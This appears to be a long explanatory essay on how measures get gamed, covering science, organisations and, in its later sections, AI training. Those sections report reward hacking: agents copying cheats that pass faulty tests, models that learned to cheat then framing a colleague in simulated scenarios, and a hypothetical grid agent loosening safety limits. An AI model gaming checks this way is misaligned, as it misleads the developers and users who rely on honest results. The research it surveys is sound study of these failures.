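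Kling may well be right about bonus schemes, but his evidence is mostly personal experience and a story, which John and colleagues call apocryphal, about a Soviet factory that made one gigantic nail to meet a target set by weight. The general claim also has exceptions in both directions. A first-price auction can use the same rule for decades, even when bidders understand it perfectly. Lithuania changed its research rules repeatedly, and researchers moved to new outlets each time. New rules probably help only when agents take longer to learn them than evaluators take to write them, or when they are harder to game than the old ones.

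Kling thinks academia is beyond repair. He believes it now rewards conformity, and that universities would reject many of the independent scholars they hired in 1950. He offers no data for this. A more precise argument holds that science can select for the wrong things even if no one is a mediocre conformist.

### How selection can spread bad research

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 labs that competed to publish. In each round, labs tested hypotheses, one in ten of which was true. A lab that found evidence for a new hypothesis got a publication. Labs that put more effort into each study made fewer mistakes but completed fewer studies. At the end of each round, one of the older labs closed, and a new lab copied the methods of one that had published a lot, with small random changes. No lab tried to cheat or chose its methods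 strategically.

The labs began with an effort of 75 on a scale from 1 to 100. In one set of simulations, Smaldino and McElreath let effort evolve, and it fell to the minimum. Their formulas show why:

| | Effort of 75 | Effort of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies per round | 0.63 | 1 |
| False hypotheses that appear true | 5% | 67% |
| Publications per round | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 88% |
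| True findings per round | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as much, so other labs copy it. It also makes more true discoveries, because it tests more hypotheses. But for every true finding it publishes seven or eight false ones, and readers can't tell which is which.

Smaldino and McElreath then had labs repeat one another's studies, and penalized a lab whose result failed to replicate by a hundred times the value of a publication. Even when half of all studies were replications, this only slowed the decline, probably because new labs copy the most successful labs rather than the average ones. If nine out of ten careless labs get caught, the one that escapes may still have the best record.

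They also looked for signs of improvement in real research by collecting 44 reviews of *statistical power*, the chance that a study detects a real effect. In the social and behavioural sciences, the average power to detect a small effect was only 24%, and it had not risen between 1960 and 2011, although methodologists had complained about it all that time. This fits the model, but the reviews don't show that power fell, as it would have if careless methods had been spreading throughout the period.

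Later models are less pessimistic. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2021) let labs spend effort on theory, which helped them choose hypotheses more likely to be true. This could restore careful research even without replication. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) found that funders could reduce false discoveries by holding a lottery among proposals that met a standard of rigour. Publishing more negative results and improving peer review made the published record more accurate, but did less to improve how labs worked without funding for rigour.

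Real research has improved in at least one field. Fraley and colleagues (2022) examined nine journals in social and personality psychology. In 2011 most of them published studies too small to detect a modest effect reliably. By 2019 the typical study in eight of the nine had at least an 80% chance of detecting one. Researchers still needed publications to get jobs, but after some famous results failed to replicate, many journals began to expect larger samples. Competition for publications can therefore reward better methods if journals ask for them. But a larger sample doesn't guarantee a good study, and researchers could learn to meet this requirement with little effort too.

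### The end of the Doing Business ranking

From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports compared how easy business regulations were to comply with, and later editions ranked up to 190 economies. Governments cared a lot about their positions. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 report to 63rd in the 2020 report. The Bank collected India's data only from Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in those two cities could raise the country's rank. Some of these reforms were useful, and a government that really simplified its rules wasn't gaming the ranking. But Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) compared the reports with surveys of companies and found that the official times for procedures such as getting a construction permit were a poor guide to how long companies actually waited.

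None of this ended the ranking. The Bank suspended it in 2020 after discovering irregularities in the data, and abandoned it in September 2021, when the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff had changed figures under pressure from their superiors. China had appeared 78th instead of 85th in the 2018 report, at a time when the Bank was asking member governments, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her role.

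The Bank needed the support of the governments it was ranking, much as Princeton needed to please its students. Outside critics had questioned for years what the ranking measured, but the Bank ended it only when altered data threatened the Bank's own reputation. It then developed a replacement, Business Ready, which still scores countries on their business rules and also surveys companies directly.

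### The systems we don't see

*Doing Business* was famous enough for its failure to make the news, but many other measures probably disappear without anyone recording why. John and colleagues note that economists have tended to treat a practice's use in real companies as evidence that it works. Survival is some evidence that a system works, but it can mislead people about why the system lasted.

Suppose governments introduce 1,000 measures. Of these, 900 are fragile, with a 20% chance of being dropped each year, and 100 are sturdy, with a 1% chance. After 20 years, about 10 fragile measures and 82 sturdy ones remain. Someone who studied only these 92 would find that about 89% were sturdy, compared with 10% of the measures originally introduced.

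In this example, governments would drop about 18% of the measures in the first year but only about 3% of those that had lasted 20 years. The share falls because the fragile measures are dropped early, even though no measure changes. The survivors would also seem to have become more resistant to gaming, and Kling might take this as a sign that they had renewed themselves.

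## Can a system survive after it stops serving its purpose?

A measure can also last because nobody with power over it needs it to work. A school that teaches badly can stay open for decades if the law makes children attend and the government pays for each pupil. Its long survival is little comfort, because the school and its grades have outlasted their purpose. Organisation theorists have several explanations for how this can happen, often without anyone intending it.

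### Looking like a proper school

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) argues that many organisations survive by having the features that people expect of them. Most people expect a proper school to employ certified teachers and follow an approved curriculum. A school with these features attracts pupils and money, while one without them looks negligent, however well it teaches.

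General rules often suit the work badly, though. An approved curriculum may be too hard for a particular class. If the school enforced it, the pupils would learn less, and if inspectors watched closely, they would find teachers ignoring it. The school can avoid both problems by keeping the curriculum as official policy without checking whether teachers follow it. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of official structure from daily work *decoupling*. Parents, officials and accreditation agencies help maintain it by rarely inspecting the work, because they assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith.

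The measure here is whether the school has the right features, which gives outsiders little idea of how much its pupils learn. Meyer and Rowan say carmakers are less secure because customers and governments can inspect each car. It is much harder to prove that a high-school graduate is defective.

Meyer and Rowan support their theory with examples. Lockheed, an American defence company, and the railway Penn Central survived financial collapse by partly becoming components of the state. The federal government usually evaluated the social programmes it only partly controlled, not the ones it controlled completely. Meyer and Rowan suggest ways to test the theory, such as comparing similar organisations in different surroundings, but they don't carry out the tests.

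They also take no position on whether decoupling is harmful overall. A teacher who quietly ignores an unsuitable curriculum may serve the pupils better than one who follows it, and people may work harder when others trust them. So although decoupling explains how a school could survive without teaching its pupils much, many decoupled schools may teach well.

### Who keeps a failing organisation going?

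*Permanently Failing Organizations* (Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker, 1989) separates how well an organisation performs from how long it lasts. As *Organizational Extinction and Complex Systems* summarises the argument, owners and managers typically want profit, while workers and clients want the organisation to continue. Everyone can be satisfied as long as it makes money. When profits fall, the owners may want to close it, and the workers and clients have a reason to resist. If they have enough power, they keep the failing organisation open for years.

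Suppose the owners of a factory could earn $1 million a year more by selling it and investing the money elsewhere. Its 300 workers would each earn $10,000 a year less in other jobs, a total loss of $3 million a year. Because the workers have more at stake, they might persuade the town to pay the owners $1 million a year to keep the factory open. It would still be failing as a business but would provide the jobs the workers want, so whether it has outlived its purpose depends on whose goal we use.

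The argument is more worrying for organisations without owners. ArtsJournal's *Are we a sector defined by our permanently failing organizations* (2012) applies it to non-profit arts groups, and counts managers, who need their salaries, among the people who depend on the organisation. A theatre's managers may then care more about keeping it open than about its artistic goals, and there are no shareholders to object.

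Meyer and Zucker give many examples of organisations that performed badly and lasted. These show that it can happen, but not how often.

### Measures that run down

Marshall Meyer also worked with Vipin Gupta on a 1994 paper, *The Performance Paradox*. They argued that measures lose their power to distinguish good performers from bad ones as people use them. Suppose five clinics see 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of their patients on time, and the health ministry begins to judge them by this figure. A few years later, the ministry can no longer use it to tell them apart. Meyer and Gupta give four possible causes:

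- *Positive learning*: the slow clinics have hired more staff and really do see patients sooner.
- *Perverse learning*: the slow clinics have found a way to start the clock later.
- *Selection*: the slow clinics have closed, and better ones have replaced them.
- *Suppression*: the clinics still differ, but the ministry has stopped publishing the differences.

Meyer and Gupta's evidence came from fields including baseball, hospitals, nuclear power and mutual funds. Meyer's later book, *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002), includes charts of the spread of batting averages over the years and the number of emergency shutdowns at the ten best and ten worst nuclear plants.

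When a measure stops being useful, managers look for a different one, since a new measure that closely tracked the old would have the same problem. According to Encyclopedia.pub, measures therefore multiply, and the new ones tend to be only weakly correlated with the old. An organisation can keep control of its staff this way without ever settling what good performance is. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002), in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector*, use "performance paradox" more simply, to mean a weak correlation between indicators and performance itself.

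Kling would probably see frequent changes of measure as renewal, but managers seem unsure. In his chapter *Finding performance*, Meyer cites surveys of American companies, mostly answered by accountants and financial controllers. The share who had helped change their company's measures rose from 35% in 1992 to 63% in 1996. The share who thought the measures supported management's aims poorly or less than adequately rose from 35% to 43% over the same period, although Meyer warns this may not be a trend.

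A bank that Meyer calls Global Financial Services changed how it paid staff several times in four years. In 1993 it began to pay staff in one region by a formula that combined financial results with other measures. Staff learned to earn large bonuses without improving profits. The bank added conditions, which made the formula hard to explain, and then let managers weigh the measures by judgement. Within several quarters pay depended mostly on financial results, which the bank had been trying to avoid.

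A measure running down doesn't prove that the goal has been lost, because positive and perverse learning can leave the clinics with the same figures. Van Thiel and Leeuw give a real example of perverse learning from the NHS, which had set a two-year limit on waits for operations. Reported waits fell, but patients waited as long as before, because the wait was counted only from the first hospital consultation and hospitals had postponed consultations.

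### How far can a measure drift?

In *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019), Oliver Braganza, later a co-author of John's, uses a computer model to study where this kind of drift stops. The model's agents could represent researchers competing for jobs. They care about keeping their place, the goal, and how hard they have to work.

Imagine two arrows that start at the same point. One is the direction of effort that raises the measure fastest, and the other is the direction that serves the goal best. The angle between them, G, describes the quality of the measure. At 0° the measure is perfect. At 90°, effort aimed only at the measure does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. An agent who puts in effort e, at an angle θ (theta) from the first arrow, produces

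measure = e cos θ and goal = e cos(G − θ).

The burden of effort is e²/t, where t is the agent's talent. An agent also gains satisfaction from serving the goal, equal to its contribution multiplied by a number g. Agents lose their place if their score stays below a cut-off set by their competitors, and they mind being below it more than they enjoy being above it.

As a simplified example, suppose G is 45°, t is 10, g is 1, and an agent needs a score of 10 to survive.

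| Direction of effort | Effort needed | Burden | Contribution to the goal | Contribution minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure only (0°) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.1 | −2.9 |
| Compromise (19.5°) | 10.6 | 11.3 | 9.6 | −1.7 |
| Goal only (45°) | 14.1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | −5.9 |

The compromise suits this agent best. It takes only 6% more effort than pursuing the measure alone and does 35% more for the goal. Fully pursuing the goal would double the effort.

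In Braganza's main simulations, agents choose how hard to work but inherit their direction. Those below the cut-off may lose their place, and each newcomer copies a successful agent's direction with a small random change. With G at 45°, the average direction drifted towards the measure at every level of competition but stopped before reaching it. Stronger competition sped up the drift but had little effect on where it ended. The end point depended on the quality of the measure and how much agents cared about the goal. When agents could also choose their direction, they stopped about twice as far from pure pursuit of the measure.

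The labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model had no such motive, and their effort fell to the minimum. Braganza thinks a partial decline better fits the evidence on real sample sizes, which were too small for decades but did not collapse. This is reasonable support for some restraint on the decline, but something other than that motive could have caused it, and nobody has measured G or g for a real profession.

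The loss is easy to miss because all the agents in the table score 10. If every agent switched from the compromise to pursuing the measure alone, progress toward the goal would fall by about a quarter, but no score would change. An evaluator who judges the system by its scores would see nothing wrong. The agents would know, but Braganza notes that much of the evidence for such losses comes from interviews, editorials and surveys, because the neglected parts of a goal are usually the hardest to count. Such evidence is easy to dismiss when the official figures look good.

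### When people adopt the measure as their own goal

Braganza's model keeps g fixed, so its agents never stop caring about the goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In what Nguyen calls *value capture*, a person with rich values that are hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number. The person then starts making decisions by the simpler version instead. Someone who starts walking for health and pleasure may end up caring about the daily step count, and pace around the kitchen at midnight to reach it.

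Value capture differs from gaming. The villagers in Hanoi who cut tails off live rats knew that the city wanted fewer rats, whereas villagers whose values had been captured would have been proud of the tails themselves.

Nguyen takes an example from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's research on American law schools. Applicants once had to think about what they wanted from a school, since some schools suited future corporate lawyers and others suited people who wanted to serve their local community. After a magazine began to rank all the schools on one scale, many applicants simply aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

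If this happened to every agent in the table, g would fall to zero and they would all pursue only the measure. The goal would lose the same quarter as before, but now nobody would complain. *Proxy failure in academia* (2024), a commentary on John and colleagues' theory, calls measures that displace the goal itself "predatory proxies". But Nguyen's case rests on philosophical argument and examples, so it can't show how many people are captured or how completely.

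### What simple measures are good for

Nguyen accepts that simple measures are useful. A professor's comments on an essay contain more information than a grade, but a university can't average four years of comments or expect an employer to read them. A shared number also lets strangers compare results and notice when someone is doing badly.

The alternative to a measure is often somebody's unaided opinion, and that can serve the goal worse. *Subjective and objective corruption of intuition and rational choice* (2024) notes that people often justify metrics on the grounds that intuitive judgements are unjust. An employer who ignores exam results, for example, may favour friends' children. Measures in public management also seem to do some good on average. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2016) reports a statistical review by Gerrish, who found that performance management had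 a small positive effect on public organisations, and an effect two or three times as large when combined with good practice. These results would overstate the benefit if the studies judged success by figures that managers had a reason to game.

Many professionals also keep their own standards. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a survey of 104 British primary head teachers that looked for eight side effects of performance measurement, including neglect of what the measure leaves out. The heads mentioned seven of these in answers to open questions. They could hardly have described these effects on their schools if they had completely adopted the measure as their goal.

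Noticing a loss doesn't always help prevent it. The Barclays employee who objected to submitting dishonest rates submitted them anyway. In most of the cases here, somebody knew the measure was failing but lacked the power to change it, or benefited from leaving it alone. The struggle Meyer and Zucker describe over who controls an organisation therefore seems a better general explanation than value capture. Value capture could still make that struggle harder by leaving fewer people to object.

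### Christiano's slow failure

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a future in which people gradually lose both the understanding and the power to correct their measures. In his example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever work, but there is no such quick test for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals that people can measure quickly and goals they can't.

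Companies would go on raising profits, at first by making useful things but eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures. For a while, people would notice these problems and improve the measures. As the systems became too complicated to understand, people would need AI to make the corrections too, and would judge those corrections by other measures. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer for some time.

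The scenario assumes that AI will improve much faster at pursuing measurable goals than at helping people with their other goals. It also assumes that competition will prevent people from stepping back, and that their independent checks will weaken as optimisation gets stronger.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2019 that people have long relied on agents who know more than they do, and that economic research on such relationships gives little reason to expect disaster when the agents become smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research in 2020 and concluded that it offers little evidence for or against Christiano's argument, partly because its models rarely include agents far more capable than the people they work for. Hanson's point therefore weakens the case for expecting the scenario but doesn't rule it out. AI could also help people check results, for example by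 reading thousands of complaints that inspectors don't have time to read. Much depends on whether people keep some source of evidence that the systems they are judging can't control.

### Telling healthy survival from empty survival

The most direct way to check whether a system still serves its purpose is to compare its score with an outcome measured independently. Suppose a district rewards schools for their results on a test, and the average rises by 30 points in five years. Researchers also give a random sample of pupils a different test on the same scale, with no reward attached, and the average on that test rises by 10. In similar districts without rewards, it rises by 4. The rewards may then have produced about 6 points of learning that pupils can use elsewhere, so the system still does some good, but much less than the 30-point rise suggests. If the average on the second test had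 risen by only 4 points, as in the other districts, there would be no sign that the rewards were helping.

A system can also survive a bad measure if an independent outcome shows that the measure is at fault. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a fall in the share of crimes solved by the Dutch police, which made the police look worse. Yet the police were arresting more offenders, and the courts were punishing more. The share fell partly because more offenders were being caught in groups, for instance for vandalism, so each arrest solved fewer crimes. The researchers who studied the figures concluded that the indicator, rather than the police, needed replacing.

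The outcome has to be one that nobody gains by inflating. Braganza suggests that parts of a goal that matter little in competition, such as whether other scientists can reproduce a result, remain useful evidence for that reason. The people who collect the evidence should also be able to publish bad news safely. Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations that depend on public confidence will try to avoid such checks, so an evaluator can't expect them to volunteer for them.

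Some harms appear too slowly or too rarely for this comparison to give much warning. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite the fireworks factory in the Dutch city of Enschede that exploded in May 2000, killing more than 20 people. Officials had renewed the factory's licence without discovering that it was operating illegally. Counting explosions would have shown nothing wrong until that day, but an inspector visiting the site might have found the illegal activities in time.

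## Do AI systems follow the same pattern?

Researchers can study gaming more closely in AI than in schools or police forces, because they can build an artificial goal and measure it exactly. So far the pattern looks similar. Training on an imperfect measure usually helps up to a point. AI models have remained useful while gaming many of their tests, partly because developers keep repairing or replacing the tests. It is much less certain that models will remain useful as they get better at finding flaws.

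### Training on a learned reward

Developers often train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is the measure, and the goal is answers that people actually prefer. When an AI system games a score like this, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

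In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because it would be expensive to have people judge enough answers to show how performance on the real goal changes during training. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and scored them with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

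They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. *Best-of-n* leaves the model alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With best-of-n, the change in the gold score closely followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd).

Here α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the answers have drifted from the original model's. If a new model is ten times as likely as the original to give each of its answers, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3.

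Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers then gains 0.83, and choosing the best of about 150 gains the maximum of 1. The gain is 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000. If the formula held that far, the gain would disappear at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which fits the same formula with log d in place of the second d.

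Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. Independent bell-curve errors wouldn't make the gold score fall as it did, so the reward models' errors must have had heavier tails or depended on the quality of the answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the safe amount of drift grows only with the logarithm of that number. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a million to double the safe drift, and the best achievable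 gain would then rise by only about 40%. Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this slow growth well, although they again used a large reward model in place of people.

### A rule for stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall with geometry. It represents each way an agent could behave as a point in a space, which has flat walls because an agent that takes one action more often has to take others less often. As in Braganza's model, the measure and the goal increase fastest in different directions.

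Imagine a room where the measure rises as you walk east, and the goal rises fastest as you walk 40° north of east. Each metre you walk east adds 1 to the measure and 0.77 to the goal. Eventually you reach a slanting wall, and you can raise the measure further only by moving along it. Whether the goal then rises or falls depends on which way the wall runs.

| Direction along the wall | Measure gained per metre | Goal gained per metre |
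|---|---|---|
| 30° south of east | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| 60° south of east | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| 60° north of east | 0.50 | 0.94 |

An evaluator may know that the two directions are at most 40° apart without knowing which side of east the goal lies on. The evaluator then can't tell the last two walls apart, because the measure rises by 0.50 per metre along both. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the evaluator can rule out a loss by stopping once the measure gains less per metre than the sine of the maximum angle, which is 0.64 here. Stopping then avoids the loss along the second wall but gives up the large gain along the third.

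They tested the idea in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 results. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. That loss may be acceptable when a decline would be dangerous, but it is probably too large when a decline would only be a nuisance. The evaluator also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger.

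### Penalising drift

A more common precaution is to penalize KL divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, so that the trained model stays close to it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

If the reward model overrates one answer in a billion by at least 1,000 points, a language model could learn to give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 10 points, but its KL divergence from the original would be only 0.15. If one answer in a billion billion is overrated by a million points, the model can gain the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 times. The KL divergence is then 0.0003, so the KL penalty hardly matters, and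 nearly all of the model's answers are no better than before. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, answers overrated by at least 1,000 points would be so rare that giving them 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of about 5,000.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that both seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring. But they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of quality, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

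A reward with an upper limit avoids the problem of enormous errors. Developers often train models to write code by running tests that the code either passes or fails, so no answer can earn more than a pass. But code can still pass the tests without doing what it should.

### Agents that copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of cheating in groups of AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, and fixed the plan for each experiment in advance.

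When agents using the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions. Of those who saw a cheating submission that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

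The check's approval made a large difference. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when shown a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Better checking didn't solve the problem. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works, even when the cheat was rejected.

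Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings. After three rounds of copying, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents had posted warnings, compared with 30% in networks where they had stayed silent. Warnings helped much less once a cheat had passed the check.

These rates depend heavily on the model and the situation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier one copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no agent could pass the faulty test honestly. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in ordinary work,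 but it is better evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave in a group.

### From cheating to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on code might also learn to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on coding problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time. The model was then given unrelated simulated scenarios, including one where it could gain influence by framing a colleague for a violation. Misbehavior increased in the models that had learned to cheat, but not in those that never did.

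Repairing the faulty problems prevented the increase. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model given this instruction still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved no more in the other scenarios than models that hadn't learned to cheat. This suggests that the wider misconduct depends partly on how the model interprets its own cheating. Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no benefit from such instructions, so they may not work reliably.

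Other experiments differ on how far cheating spreads. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in a small test environment carried over to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded the model gpt-oss-20b for cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new coding problems, but only slightly on two other tests of reward hacking.

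Developers have an obvious reason to repair their measures, and they often do so during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes 305 fixes to training environments during a single run. Some environments had leaked the answers, and others contained tasks with missing instructions. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that developers also removed leaked answers after noticing that their models were using them. In both cases, training survived much gaming because the developers were looking for it, though a list of repairs can't show how many flaws they missed.

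### Benchmarks that wear out

Developers also compare finished models using public tests called benchmarks, which can quickly become less useful. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, which experts selected from a larger set in 2024. A model has to fix each problem, and hidden tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped create.

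OpenAI gave two reasons. First, its engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests rejected any solution that didn't use a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned. Second, models had seen problems or solutions during training, which is called *contamination*. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems. This could have happened without deliberate cheating, because the problems came from public websites that developers use for training.

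The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain.

Small differences between the best models had therefore become hard to interpret. If every model had memorized the same problems, the ranking would still hold despite the inflated scores, but OpenAI didn't test whether exposure was equal. A 40-point gap, which amounts to 200 problems, would probably still have been meaningful. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge because it competes in these rankings, though it did report contamination in its own model.

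OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these problems were also broken and withdrew its recommendation. Even if models had gone from failing all the broken problems to passing them all, that would explain only about 30 of the 57 points gained, so the rest must have come from sound problems. Contamination could have contributed, but OpenAI had found it to be rarer than on the earlier benchmark. The scores were probably still a reasonable guide to large improvements, though a poor one to which leading model was best.

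A retired benchmark can also stay in use. *Maco-RL*, published nine months after OpenAI's announcement, still used SWE-bench Verified to evaluate its models. A familiar benchmark lets developers compare their results with older ones.

### Does tolerance shrink as AI gets stronger?

People can keep using AI models that hack their rewards because a test score is rarely the last check. A programmer who asks for code can run it, and a company whose models do well only on tests may lose customers to a rival. John and colleagues expect selection on evaluators to impose this kind of discipline, and it has the same weaknesses here. Customers may not notice a fault that appears rarely or harms somebody else, and some may choose a model only for its high scores.

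Stronger optimisation makes rare flaws matter more. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in a reward model and outscores every honest answer. The best of 100 answers would be one of these only 1% of the time, so a developer might never see one in testing. The best of 10,000 would be one 63% of the time, and the best of 60,000 almost always. Thousands of copies of the same model may also share a weakness, whereas a ministry's hospitals might not all discover the same trick.

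A more capable model isn't necessarily worse in this respect. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the larger model exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one. But they compared only two sizes, and neither model could plan or act over long periods as current agents can.

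*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a system eventually stops being able to tolerate gaming if the objective stays fixed and depends only on outcomes. One of its examples is an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent could reduce them by loosening the safety limits, at the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because nobody would accept its changes to the software. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. They also prove that a sufficiently limited agent can do some good with an objective that contains very little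 of this information, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

The main theorem from Marklund and colleagues assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues argue wouldn't help enough, but it still rules out learning about one group from another. The results also don't cover developers who revise the objective as they go. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacking has been benign and that developers can usually correct it. Maier and colleagues, who would not rely on correction, argue that training always leaves some gap between what developers intend and what a model does, so developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

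Much then depends, as in Christiano's scenario, on whether people can find flaws faster than AI systems exploit them. Human checking is slow. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems in OpenAI's first audit, and the replacement benchmark was nearly exhausted within months. AI can speed up the checking. In the second audit, AI agents working with a human reviewer found 200 broken problems, while a separate team of engineers found 249. AI checkers might overlook the same faults as the models they check, but in Vaid's experiment the reviewer was a copy of the model it was reviewing and still rejected nearly every cheat. However, those cheats broke an explicit rule in the instructions, and a reviewer would find it harder to catch a model exploiting a flaw that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

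## How should a measure be designed when gaming is certain?

An evaluator who can't find every flaw in a measure before the agents do can still choose how much reward to attach to it, how to calculate it, what to tell the agents, and how much cheating to tolerate. Each choice can limit the damage, but each has drawbacks that often harm agents who never gamed the measure as well.

### How strong should the reward be?

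In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs where an employer can measure only some of the work. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The school asks for 20 hours on tested skills and 20 on encouraging curiosity, and the teacher has no reason to refuse. Then the school adds a small bonus for test results. An hour on tested skills now pays slightly more than an hour on anything else, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on them.

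Holmström and Milgrom prove that in a model like this, the employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus if the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work. This result depends on the teacher treating all hours as interchangeable. Real teachers get tired of drilling and care about more than the test, so a small bonus would probably shift only some of their time. That supports weak incentives, though not necessarily fixed pay.

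George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) gives a simple rule for how weak they should be. As in Braganza's model, the effort that raises the measure fastest points at some angle θ away from the effort that best serves the goal. Suppose an agent earns b for each unit of the measure, and the burden of effort e is e²/2. The agent then puts in an effort of b, all of it aimed at the measure, which adds b cos θ to the goal. After subtracting the burden, for which the employer has to compensate the agent, the net gain is

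b cos θ − b²/2.

This is largest when b = cos θ, if we ignore any risk to the agent from errors in the measure.

| Angle between measure and goal | Best bonus rate | Net gain at the best rate | Net gain at a rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
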